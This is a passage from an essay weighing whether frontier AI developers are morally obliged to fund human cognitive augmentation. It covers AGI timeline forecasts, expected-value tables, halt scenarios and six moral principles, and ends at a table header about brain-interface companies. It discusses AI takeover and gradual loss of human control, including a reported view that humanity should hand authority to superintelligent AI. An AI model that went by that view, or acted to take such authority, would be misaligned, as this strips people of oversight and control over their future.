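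Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They report that METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues have also changed their minds quickly. They wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that their dates had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, all of them had settled on 2027.

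Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times the task length that OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times Google's figure. But a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so at METR's pace AI's performance in real work would reach the current benchmark level in a year and a half. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, though four months is a short period from which to infer a slower trend. The benchmark trend itself looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time always changed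 by less than 10 per cent.

Even after AI takes over AI research, superintelligence might not follow at once. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) shifted strongly towards expecting early automation, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back such an explosion. A delay of a few years would help people developing software, but a child conceived today would still be at primary school at the end of it.

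### Why TsviBT would fund a slow method anyway

TsviBT accepts that genetic methods would be almost useless against AI risk if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came within fifteen years, but doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AGI in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten. More recently, TsviBT has argued that today's models got most of their abilities by copying what people had written, so their rapid rise is weak evidence that they can form good new ideas. TsviBT also doubts that AI will speed up the most important AI research much, because writing code isn't what holds it back.

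METR's estimate for Anthropic counts against this last point. So do preliminary results cited in the August forecast, in which the model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (roughly, judging which research is promising) on tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is still reasonable to assign some probability to a wait of twenty years or more, but there is less reason to do so than in 2023.

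The instability of the forecasts supports TsviBT too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks how individual forecasters revised their dates. Only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. People whose dates swing like this should probably consider a wide range of dates plausible, including both the next two years and the 2050s.

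TsviBT next argues that augmentation is neglected, so a newcomer might be the third person trying to speed it up rather than the 3,000th working on AI safety or the 300th working on AI regulation. Being third is an advantage only if the work can matter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both how likely each scenario is and how much good someone could do in it. Suppose a donor thinks AI is 80 per cent likely to come too soon for augmentation to help. Augmentation would still be the better choice if a dollar spent on it did more than four times as much good in the other 20 per cent of cases as a dollar spent on safety work would do in the 80 per cent. The threshold is higher if safety work helps in both.

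An outside donor might reasonably make that bet, but a frontier developer has less reason to, because it can affect the short scenario directly by slowing its own work or making its next model safer.

TsviBT's remaining argument is that augmentation would weaken the motive for building AGI. The children wouldn't need to grow up in time for this to happen, and it might be enough for augmentation to be visibly on track. *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* includes a similar hope, that germline engineering could offer "an alternative vision to AGI". But for an AI company, the prospect of human geniuses in the 2050s doesn't compete with a product it can sell next year, and TsviBT presumes the effect would be small.

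### What a few years' head start is worth

The value of bringing a method forward depends on how likely AI is to reach its decisive moment during the years gained. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grant makes enhanced researchers available in 27 years instead of 30. The grant helps only if the decisive moment falls between those dates, because before year 27 the researchers would be too late either way, and after year 30 they would have been ready without the grant. If the chance of the moment arriving is 2 per cent in each of the three years, and the researchers would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the grant lowers the overall risk by 3 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.6 percentage points.

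Someone who trusts the expert panel would consider 2 per cent a year only a little high. The panel's medians imply a probability of about 20 per cent for the fifteen years from 2050 to 2065. That is 1.3 per cent a year, which would make the gain 0.4 points.

Now suppose decisive AI is 95 per cent likely to come within ten years. If the remaining 5 per cent is spread evenly over the following fifty years, each year gets 0.1 per cent, and the gain falls from 0.6 points to 0.03. If decisive AI is certain to come within ten years, the gain is zero.

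*The benefit of intervening sooner* (TsviBT, 2022) makes this calculation in more detail. In that model, nothing useful happens for twenty years after an augmentation method is ready. The enhanced people then work through ten successive stages of alignment research, each taking two years on average. In every year that AGI hasn't already ruined the world, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will. Having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk of ruin by about 2.3 percentage points.

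The result is very sensitive to the 5 per cent, which TsviBT calls a fairly aggressive assumption. Putting higher figures into the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Yearly chance of ruin | Even odds of ruin within | Gain from having the method in 5 years, not 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14 years | 2.3 points |
| 10 per cent | 7 years | 0.4 points |
| 20 per cent | 3 years | 0.006 points |

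Lifland and colleagues' dates are closest to the bottom row. But someone who thinks the bottom row is 80 per cent likely and the top row 20 per cent likely should still expect a gain of nearly half a point, almost all of it because the short forecasts might be wrong. This is the best form of TsviBT's argument, and a good answer to the claim that a likely date of 2027 makes slow methods worthless.

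The model also generously assumes that AGI means ruin unless the plan succeeds, and that the plan nearly always succeeds given enough time. TsviBT partly acknowledges this, and also concedes that speeding up such a plan by five or ten years may be implausible. If enhanced researchers cut the risk by only ten percentage points, as in the invented example, every gain in the table shrinks to a tenth.

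With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.6 percentage point cut in the risk that everyone dies would save nearly 50 million lives on average. But the same calculation gives an enormous figure for any effective safety project, so it can't show that augmentation is the best use of the money.

### If governments halt AI development, and if they don't

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the timing problem by assuming that AI development stops first. The value of their plan depends on how long that halt lasts, and without a halt it is about what the bottom rows of the table show.

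For strong genetic methods to arrive in time, a halt would probably have to last 25 to 30 years, long enough to finish the research and for the first children to grow up. Some prominent proposals for a slowdown are much shorter. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 date, and Larsen want an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Under their plan, a child conceived at the start would be about nine when superintelligence arrived.

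A long halt would also have to be very secure. A treaty with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 45 per cent chance of collapsing within thirty years. People alive now would lose any cures a safe superintelligence could have brought them in that time, which would add to the pressure to end the halt.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped devise the reversal test, is more hopeful about an agreement. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because if progress is gradual, their leaders will see the danger as systems become more capable. He may be right, but leaders who act only once the danger is plain will have little time left, and a sudden jump in capabilities would leave them none.

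Starting early makes sense as insurance in case a halt does come. A contributor to *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* who works on gene editing expects that smart people working now are the most likely to solve alignment, but thinks it would be unfortunate to win a pause and have no plan for using it. By the arithmetic above, having the researchers a year sooner is worth about as much as making the halt last a year longer, so a donor should compare what each would cost. The expected gain also depends on the chance of getting a halt. If that chance is 10 per cent, and the method would bring 0.6 points under a halt and nothing otherwise, the expected gain is 0.06 points.

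### Safe AI first, augmentation afterwards

The opposite order is to make AI safe, then have it develop augmentation. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could probably solve the biology much faster than human laboratories, and with fewer mistakes on children. Anyone who wants augmentation for its own sake and expects safe AI soon therefore has a strong reason to wait. This order also fits Sutskever's suggestion that people become part-AI, which he made reluctantly and for a world where AI is already obedient.

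The proposal to build superintelligence first and augment people afterwards doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because it assumes that people will have solved the problem for which they want enhanced researchers. If alignment fails, there will be no later chance to augment anyone. Which should come first therefore depends on whether today's researchers, with AI's help, can make superintelligence safe. A developer that plans to build it is betting that they can. For that developer, paying for embryo research now would be a hedge against its own plan failing, but a poor one, since the failure would probably come before the resulting children had grown up.

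A middle course is to use today's AI to speed up augmentation research before anyone builds a superintelligence. AI can already help to analyse genetic data and choose which experiments to run. How much time this saves depends on how much of the work is waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a genetic method needs ten years of research and then twenty years for the children to grow up. If AI made the research five times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to 22, and even instant research would leave 20. A treatment for adults that needed five years of analysis and five of experiments on people would fall from ten years to six if AI made only the analysis five times faster. AI's help therefore makes adult methods relatively more attractive, although TsviBT favours genetics.

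AI also speeds up AI research, probably more than it speeds up biology, because programs run faster than cells divide. So without a halt to AI development, AI's help would probably leave augmentation further behind AI. Augmentation would gain most if governments stopped the development of more powerful models but let biologists keep using the existing ones.

### What could still help if AI comes soon

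If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, only methods that work on today's adults within months can help. That leaves stimulants, whose effects are small, and thinking tools, which developers can build and then test on their own safety staff. The tools would have to improve people's judgement quickly, but existing AI help has sometimes made it worse.

New treatments for adults become possible with about ten more years, whether because progress slows or because governments agree to something like Kokotajlo and Larsen's plan. TsviBT doubts that they would be quick to develop. Nobody knows which change to an adult brain would make it much smarter, so researchers would have to try many, one after another. Each trial might take months or years, and each volunteer might supply a single data point after a year. TsviBT thinks a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could run enough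 of these experiments in parallel to have some hope, and would probably leave genetics to join one. A frontier developer could afford to start on the cheapest part, finding out which changes are worth trying.

Embryo selection, germline editing and repeated selection in cultured cells take a generation to produce results. Funding them for AI safety is a bet that AI will take decades longer than its builders expect, or that governments will stop it for that long.

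## What could make funding augmentation a moral obligation?

Six moral principles might oblige a developer to fund augmentation: the duties to help others in general, to compensate people for imposing risk on them, to repair harm, to keep promises, to help when one is especially able to, and to give a fair return for the writing that companies used to train their models. Most philosophers who defend these principles never discuss AI developers or augmentation, so it is usually someone else who infers that the principles apply to augmentation.

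A principle must meet three conditions to support an obligation to fund augmentation. It must bind companies, not only individuals or governments. It must require funding augmentation in particular, since a developer could pay for safety research, hand out cash or pay more tax instead. It must also still hold when the cost is high and rival companies contribute nothing.

### Can a company owe anything?

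The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that only people have real responsibilities. As de los Reyes (2022) explains in *The All‑Stakeholders‑Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence*, Friedman thought managers should make as much money as possible for shareholders within the law and "ethical custom". Even this view leaves room for some duties, because ethical custom forbids breaking promises and poisoning neighbours, whether or not it requires charity.

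The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be responsible in its own right if it faces a moral choice, can assess the options and controls which one it takes. Suppose a company's three directors agree to fund augmentation if a majority votes that AI is a serious risk and a majority votes that augmentation would reduce that risk. Ana believes both claims, Ben believes only that the risk is serious, and Chloe believes only that augmentation would help. Both votes pass two to one, so the company pays, even though two directors reject the case for paying. It would therefore be odd to attribute the decision only to the directors.

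If companies can't have duties, any duty to fund augmentation must fall on particular people. Mejia (2020), in *Which Duties of Beneficence Should Agents Discharge on Behalf of Principals?*, starts from the view that managers work for shareholders. He argues that managers must carry out various "narrow" duties of beneficence on shareholders' behalf, but not "wide" duties of charity. A wide duty leaves open whom to help and how much, while a narrow one, such as a duty of rescue, leaves much less choice. On Mejia's account, managers would have to spend the company's money on augmentation only if the duty to fund it were narrow.

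### A general duty to help

The simplest argument treats a developer like any other rich party that could do some good:

1. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so.
2. A frontier developer could prevent something very bad by funding augmentation.
3. The money would cost it nothing morally significant.
4. So it ought to fund augmentation.

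The opening premise comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries ought to send money to the refugees instead of buying clothes they don't need. He also defends a stronger version, that people must keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

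Singer had people and governments in mind, but the principle extends easily to companies. If a water company could save the child by opening a valve, few people would think that being a company excused it from doing so.

Singer's argument does not establish a duty to fund augmentation, because a duty to prevent very bad things directs money to whatever prevents the most of them. A developer that expects safety research or malaria nets to prevent more should fund those instead. Singer could also point to people who were already dying and to an estimate that keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, but nobody can give a similar figure for augmentation.

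Immanuel Kant's duty to make other people's happiness one of our aims is less specific still, because it is an imperfect duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* lists scholarships and communal support for health research as common examples of beneficence, and asks whether such acts are obligatory or "merely the pursuit of optional moral ideals". Even if some such giving is obligatory, a developer could meet the obligation by endowing scholarships, without funding any augmentation research.

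Philosophers disagree about how much someone owes when others don't pay. Singer argues that even if £5 from everyone would be enough, a person can't stop at £5 when others aren't giving. Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people need only do what would be their fair share if everybody did theirs. Suppose five equally rich developers ought to pay for a $500 million programme and four refuse. The fifth owes $100 million on Murphy's view, but up to the whole $500 million on Singer's, as long as it can pay without sacrificing anything morally significant.

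Competition could make the sacrifice significant. If funding augmentation slowed down a careful developer and let a reckless one overtake it, everyone might be worse off. *Cognitive assets and defensive acceleration* describes this as a collective action problem, in which each company might accept a commitment if all the others did too, but won't make it alone. The worry is serious if a developer has to give up a large share of its computing power, but a $100 million grant is unlikely to slow down a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year.

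### Compensation for imposing risk

A developer may owe more than an ordinary rich company because of what it is doing to other people:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on people without their consent owes them compensation.
2. Frontier developers impose such a risk on everyone.
3. Funding augmentation would compensate those people.
4. So frontier developers ought to fund augmentation.

People who work in AI supply some of the evidence that the risk is serious. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles put the probability of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. She also asks where most people's consent would come into a plan to hand humanity's future to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, warn that people could gradually and permanently lose their influence as machines replace their work,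 since governments and economies serve people partly because they need that work. This could happen even if no AI turned against anyone.

A developer would still owe this debt even if its work were justified because the benefits outweigh the risk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who, caught in a blizzard, breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner for the furniture.

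Saying that rivals would build the same AI anyway is also a weak defense. If two factories each release enough poison to kill the fish in a river, neither can avoid paying by arguing that the other would have killed them. Companies regularly pay for damage of this kind, so the principle passes the tests on companies and on rivals.

The weak premise is that funding augmentation would compensate people for the risk AI developers impose on them. Compensation normally goes to the people who bear the risk, in a form they value, but a grant for embryo research would mostly benefit families that don't exist yet. Cash wouldn't work either, because developers would owe too much. If a developer adds a 0.1 per cent chance that all eight billion people die, that amounts to 8 million expected deaths. At $1 million each, far less than the value US regulators place on saving a life, the developer would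 owe $8 trillion.

When nobody could pay for the damage a disaster would cause, the duty is to make the disaster less likely, usually through safety research or slower development. The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe is the exception, because people would lose their influence by becoming less useful than machines, and augmentation might keep them useful for longer. But this would only be a remedy if something limited how capable AI became. Without a limit, AI would still surpass augmented people, as a car would still outrun the cyborg horse in Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy.

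### Repair of harm

Stephen's hint that AI companies owe something for weakening human intelligence can be developed into an argument:

1. Anyone who harms people with a product they could have made safer ought to repair the harm.
2. Some AI products have left learners less able to think for themselves.
3. Funding augmentation would repair this.
4. So the companies that sold those products ought to fund augmentation.

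The argument clearly applies to companies, since they made the product. There is good evidence of harm to beginners, but the evidence for experienced professionals is mixed. Part of the responsibility lies with users, who often want an answer more than they want to learn. But a company shares the responsibility if it knows this and could change how its tutor responds to schoolchildren.

Repair means returning people to where they would otherwise have been. Someone who missed a term of trigonometry, for example, is owed trigonometry lessons rather than a brain implant. The cheapest remedy is often to change the product. Cognitive augmentation, by definition, takes people beyond their starting point, so this principle supports it only where the same tool would also repair the harm.

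A developer is most likely to have a duty to fund augmentation when nobody can identify the people its products have harmed. In American class actions, courts sometimes send unclaimed settlement money to a charity whose work is close to the victims' interests. By analogy, a developer that had harmed an unknown number of learners could fund independent tests of how AI affects skills, along with tools that make users reason. The duty would extend as far as the harm done by its own products, regardless of what rivals did. It would not cover embryo selection or brain emulation.

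### Promises to keep people in charge

Developers have also made commitments, and a promise can create a duty where there was none before:

1. A company ought to keep its promises, and so ought to do whatever is necessary to keep them.
2. Frontier developers have promised to keep people in charge of AI.
3. People can't stay in charge of AI far more capable than themselves unless someone augments their thinking.
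4. So frontier developers ought to fund augmentation.

OpenAI has made the most explicit commitments. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI must remain subject to human control, should increase people's capabilities, and should not "replace human judgment about what matters". They expect that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term role for people.

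Leaders at other companies made similar statements during a dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and thought that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes.

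The leaders of competing companies therefore agree, at least in public, that people should stay in charge. But Amodei himself gave a reason to doubt that such statements commit anyone to much. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei also opposes letting AI govern but often welcomes letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. A company could therefore automate a great deal of human thinking and still claim to have kept people in charge in his sense.

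Whether the statements are promises depends on what counts as a promise. On T. M. Scanlon's influential account, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), someone who deliberately leads others to expect an action, knowing that they want to be able to count on it, must normally do it. Altman and Pachocki's document, which uses the word "commitment" and appeared under the company's name, comes fairly close to a promise in this sense. Altman's remark, also in Mills's report, that he wants people to have "the agency over the future" only expresses a wish. It also matters whether the speaker represents the company. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, examines how people can retain control of their institutions. He is OpenAI's head of strategic futures and published the essay on OpenAI's website, but a note at the top states that the views are his own, so he has promised nothing on the company's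 behalf.

Even a firm promise of human control would oblige a developer to fund augmentation only if there were no other way to keep the promise. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If so, humans would be in control only formally, and improving their understanding might be the only way to change that. But a developer could also protect human control by building weaker AI, making its systems explain themselves, or keeping them out of government. Altman and Pachocki mention another option, slowing frontier development when necessary. Patients, too, stay in charge of their treatment without becoming doctors, as long as they can refuse it and get a second opinion from another doctor who understands it. The argument for augmentation is strongest for superintelligence, because there might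 be nobody else who understands it well enough to give a second opinion.

Elon Musk is the only person in Mills's report who connects human control with augmentation. He predicts that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence, but he hasn't suggested that other developers owe anyone a brain interface.

This principle deals well with cost and competition, because a company's promise still binds it when its rivals have made none. A company worried about paying alone can make its pledge conditional on others joining, and *Cognitive assets* suggests that developers could agree on shared principles through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Precise pledges are also easier to enforce, though not by much. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to research on aligning superintelligence. A year later Fortune reported, citing people familiar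 with the work, that the team never received it. The pledge was at least precise enough for people to see that the company had fallen short, which they couldn't do with a promise as vague as empowering humanity.

### A special ability to help

1. A company with a rare ability to rescue people from a catastrophe ought to use it.
2. Frontier developers have a rare ability to augment human thinking.
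3. Without augmentation, people face a catastrophe.
4. So frontier developers ought to fund augmentation.

The business ethicist Thomas Dunfee asked in 2006 whether companies with "unique competencies" for rescuing victims of catastrophes have special obligations. He was thinking of the drug companies that controlled effective HIV treatments while millions died in sub-Saharan Africa. De los Reyes raises the same question about the companies that refused to share their mRNA vaccine technology during the COVID-19 pandemic. By contrast, Merck owned a drug for river blindness that no other company could have given away, and in 1987 it decided to give the drug to anyone who needed it.

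Frontier developers resemble Merck in the case of thinking tools. They alone can change how their most capable models respond, and they have the usage records that would show whether people are reasoning or copying. They have no comparable advantage in genetics or brain implants, where they could supply money, but so could anyone else with enough of it. Their rarest ability is to study the safety of their own unreleased models, which outsiders can't do without permission, so the principle favours safety research over augmentation.

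Dunfee's patients were also already dying, and the drugs worked. A developer that funded augmentation would be paying for an unproven safeguard against a catastrophe that may not happen.

De los Reyes argues that the duty applies when managers judge that the company can afford to help, after considering everyone with a stake in it. It binds managers who are personally committed to humanity's well-being, because refusing would undermine their integrity. The duty is therefore weak when costs are high and, oddly, doesn't bind a cynical manager. But the argument fits AI unusually well, because AI executives claim to be working for all of humanity more often than most other executives do. On this account, those who mean it have the strongest duty.

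### A fair return for humanity's writing

1. Anyone who gains greatly by using other people's work owes them a fair return.
2. Frontier developers built their models on the writing of millions of people, mostly without paying them.
3. Funding augmentation would be a fair return.
4. So frontier developers ought to fund augmentation.

Much of that writing was a kind of gift. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution on a public forum. The post mostly benefits strangers, since the engineer already has the benefit of the fix. An AI company that trains on millions of such posts gains from all of them.

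Robert Nozick's best-known objection to duties to repay benefits seems weak here. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who take turns running an entertaining public-address system. He denied that enjoying the broadcasts obliges you to give up a day to run the system, because nobody asked whether you wanted it. AI developers, however, chose to collect the writing they train their models on.

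The law may have allowed AI companies to copy people's writing. Potter's *The Cognitive Commons* traces the companies' defence to the American ruling that Google could scan whole books because its searchable database served a different purpose from the books. But even if a court finds the copying lawful and writers can't sue, it hasn't decided whether the companies should share their gains. Developers can fairly reply that they already do, since hundreds of millions of people use free versions of their chatbots. However, people who wrote forum posts get no more from a free chatbot than people who wrote nothing.

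Again, the argument shows at most that augmentation is one acceptable form of return among several. The pleasing symmetry of improving human thought in return for using it to train models isn't a reason to choose augmentation. The writers might prefer payment. If people stop posting because they ask a chatbot instead, the obvious remedy is to support the forums, archives and reference works that the models depend on. A tax would return some of the gain to the public, including writers whom nobody can trace.

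### How the six arguments compare

| Principle | Does it bind companies? | Does it require augmentation? | Does it survive high cost and idle rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to help | Probably, though Mejia would exclude wide duties of charity | No; money should go where it prevents most harm | Yes for Singer; only a fair share for Murphy |
| Compensation for risk | Yes | Only where it is the best way to lower the risk or preserve people's influence | Yes |
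| Repair of harm | Yes | Tools and teaching that restore skills, but not strong augmentation | Yes, up to the harm done |
| Promises | Yes, if the company made the promise | Only if people can't stay in charge without it | Yes, unless the promise was conditional |
| Special ability | Disputed | Thinking tools at most; safety research fits better | Only while the company can afford it |
| Fair return | Yes | No; payment or support for shared knowledge would do | Yes, in proportion to the gain |

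Most of the arguments fail in the middle column. The principles that bind companies most firmly concern what a company has done or said, but a company can satisfy each of them in some cheaper or more direct way than funding augmentation. The case for thinking tools is much stronger than the case for other methods, because these tools could restore lost skills, help people supervise AI and make use of an ability that only developers have. A developer that builds AI tutors and makes promises about human control therefore has several reasons to pay for tools that improve reasoning, and together these reasons may amount to an obligation even if none does so alone. The reasons do not combine in this way for embryo selection or germline editing.

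### If enhancement is itself a duty

John Harris and Julian Savulescu argue more directly that enhancing people can be a moral duty in its own right. In *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), Harris argues that no moral line separates curing the sick from improving the healthy, since the reason to do either is that it protects people from harm or makes their lives better. Schools exist partly to make children more capable, and Harris thinks we would have the same reason to use a safe drug or genetic change that did so.

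In a 2007 article, Savulescu compares two families. One has a brilliant child whose mind will decline to average without a cheap dietary supplement. The other has a child with an average mind that the same supplement would make brilliant. Neither child's parents bother to provide it. Savulescu thinks that if the first parents do wrong, so do the second, because both children end up average when they could have been brilliant. His 2001 principle of procreative beneficence applies the idea to reproduction, holding that couples should select, of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. He would let others try to persuade the parents, but not force them.

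These duties fall on people who already have the choice. A parent who withholds an available supplement fails a particular child, which isn't true of a company that never invented it. Someone could extend the parents' duty to funders by arguing that when parents ought to do something they can't yet do, others should help make it possible, as governments build schools because children need an education. That is plausible, but it again relies on general beneficence, and it applies to governments and every rich donor as much as to AI developers. Adults may refuse even treatment that would benefit them, so a duty to make enhancement available to them would not include a duty to get them to accept it.

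Michael Sandel rejects this approach in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He objects more to the desire for mastery behind enhancement than to any harm it causes. He argues that parents should accept a child as a gift, not as a product of their design. He accepts medicine because healing restores a person's natural abilities. A funder who pays for research isn't designing a child, so this part of his argument applies mainly to parents. His argument also wouldn't rule out a duty to repair deskilling, because that would restore abilities people used to have.

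Another part of his argument applies more directly to funders. Sandel thinks people share with the less fortunate partly because they see their own talents as luck. If talents become a choice, the successful may feel they owe others nothing, and parents may be blamed for not enhancing a child. No single couple could cause this, but whoever pays to make enhancement common might. He also warns against altering human nature to fit the world when we could alter the world to fit human beings. A company would be doing this if it made ordinary minds uncompetitive and then paid to upgrade them.

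Sandel's critics reply that teaching a child to read also expresses a desire to shape the child, and nobody objects to that. They have a point, and his view is too contested to show that funding enhancement is wrong. But his view still matters to whether companies are obliged to fund it, because people who reasonably think enhancement is corrupting will not agree that a company owes it to them.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar argued that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and that nothing obliges us to create beings who might replace or govern us. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) thinks this is a weak case against gradual, democratic enhancement but a strong one against superintelligent AI. If he is right, developers who worry about enhanced humans should worry more about the AI they are building.

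### Paying instead of stopping

Keep The Future Human, an essay against building artificial general intelligence, predicts that on the present course people will lose or give up control of powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect worse. If these predictions are right, a developer's first duty is to stop building such AI, and funding augmentation would not excuse it from that duty.

Philosophers have examined this objection most closely in the case of carbon offsets. A satirical website called Cheatneutral once offered to offset adultery by paying somebody else to stay faithful, which would leave the betrayed partner no better off. John Broome's *Climate Matters* (2012) argues that carbon is different, because someone who emits a tonne and removes a tonne leaves the atmosphere as it was, and so does no harm through climate change. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity's *Offsetting and Risk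 Imposition* (2022) concludes that pairing a risky act with one that removes an equal risk only sometimes makes the whole course of conduct permissible.

Augmentation is a poor offset for AI risk. For the comparison with carbon offsets to hold, it would have to remove about as much danger as the developer adds, for the same people, in time to protect them. Suppose a company adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction over the next five years, and its grant removes one point from the risk in the 2050s. If the earlier disaster happens, nobody will be alive in the 2050s to benefit, and people who die of old age before then will have borne the added risk without benefiting from the grant. Both amounts are also guesses, and the company has an interest in overestimating the reduction. Safety research on the model that creates the danger comes much closer to removing the risk the developer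 added.

A developer that will not stop still has duties, because someone who does wrong can do it in better or worse ways. A drunk driver ought not to be on the road, but while he is there he ought to drive slowly. Driving slowly doesn't make him innocent, and he can't defend himself by saying that he was never going to stop. Similarly, a regulator or an employee can press a developer to reduce the damage without agreeing that it may continue. The developer then owes whatever reduces the damage most, which, given the evidence about timing, is unlikely to be genetic research. Tools that help people catch its AI's mistakes are a better candidate.

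The payment could earn the company goodwill and make it less likely that development will stop. Critics who would rather have the money than nothing could insist that the company describe it as a partial remedy, and that governments disregard it when deciding whether development may continue.

### Can a company owe selflessness?

Some people would say that funding augmentation at a loss is supererogatory, meaning good but not required. The standard examples of such acts come from J. O. Urmson's *Saints and Heroes* (1958), in which a doctor volunteers to work in a plague-stricken city and a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Nobody would have blamed the doctor for staying at home or the soldier for taking cover.

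Singer thinks people treat far too many acts as charity rather than duty. He argues that giving to famine relief feels like charity only because our society is used to calling it that, and that where a rich man who gives 5 per cent of his income counts as very generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. Urmson suggested that duties exist to rule out behaviour that would make social life intolerable. Singer accepts that this may explain where people draw the line between duty and charity, but denies that it justifies drawing it there.

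"Selfless" can describe someone's motive or what they give up. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that duty covers what people do and not why they do it, because nobody can produce a motive at will. If he is right, a developer can be obliged to fund augmentation but not to do so from a selfless motive, and it would meet the obligation even if it gave the money to gain publicity.

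How much we must sacrifice to help others is a harder question. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, describes a minimal view on which we must help only people to whom we stand in some special relation. On this view, it is hard to explain why anyone should save a stranger's life even when doing so takes little sacrifice. More stringent views avoid that difficulty but leave the "intractable problem" of how much to sacrifice. Philosophers who want a limit usually argue that somebody who gave away every spare hour and pound would have no room for friends, music or plans of their own.

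A company has no personal life to protect. Its shareholders, staff and customers bear the cost of its generosity and may have claims of their own, and a payment that ruined the company could harm many of them. But a large developer, or a founder with billions, could fund a substantial research programme without anyone having to give up pursuits such as music. The comparison with Urmson's soldier overstates their sacrifice unless the sum is large enough to threaten the company or change how its founders live.

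Even when donating is optional, it may be wrong to choose a much less effective cause. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton imagines two children trapped in a collapsing building. You would lose your arms whether you saved one child or both, so it is permissible to stay outside. But if you go in, it would be wrong to save only one. Similarly, a founder might decide to give away $100 million, believing it would do ten times as much good in safety research as in augmentation. Funding augmentation may then be wrong, even though keeping the money would have been permissible. Horton points out that someone unwilling to save both children would then seem obliged to save neither. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and people who want research funded should not tell the founder to keep the money.

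## Is there a market for cognitive enhancement?

If customers would pay enough for better thinking, companies would develop ways to provide it without being obliged to. People already buy coffee, private lessons and memory pills. But most of the investment that appears to be in enhancement is going into medical devices, which patients and their insurers will pay for.

### Brain interfaces are a medical business

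PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised by 31 selected companies that make brain implants or related devices, including commitments that investors may not yet have paid. At least $1.8 billion of this comes from deals announced or reported in 2026. A speaker in the Milken Institute's *Mind Over Matter* (2026) put 2025 private investment in all neurotechnology at over $1 billion, so annual investment seems to be rising.

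Neuralink and Science Corporation account for 45 per cent of the total. The index leaves out some deals that might overlap with others, so it probably undercounts. It lists $703 million for Science, but the company has raised more than $900 million, according to *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* (Dina, 2026).

| Company | Financing in the index | What it may sell its device for |
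|---|---|---|
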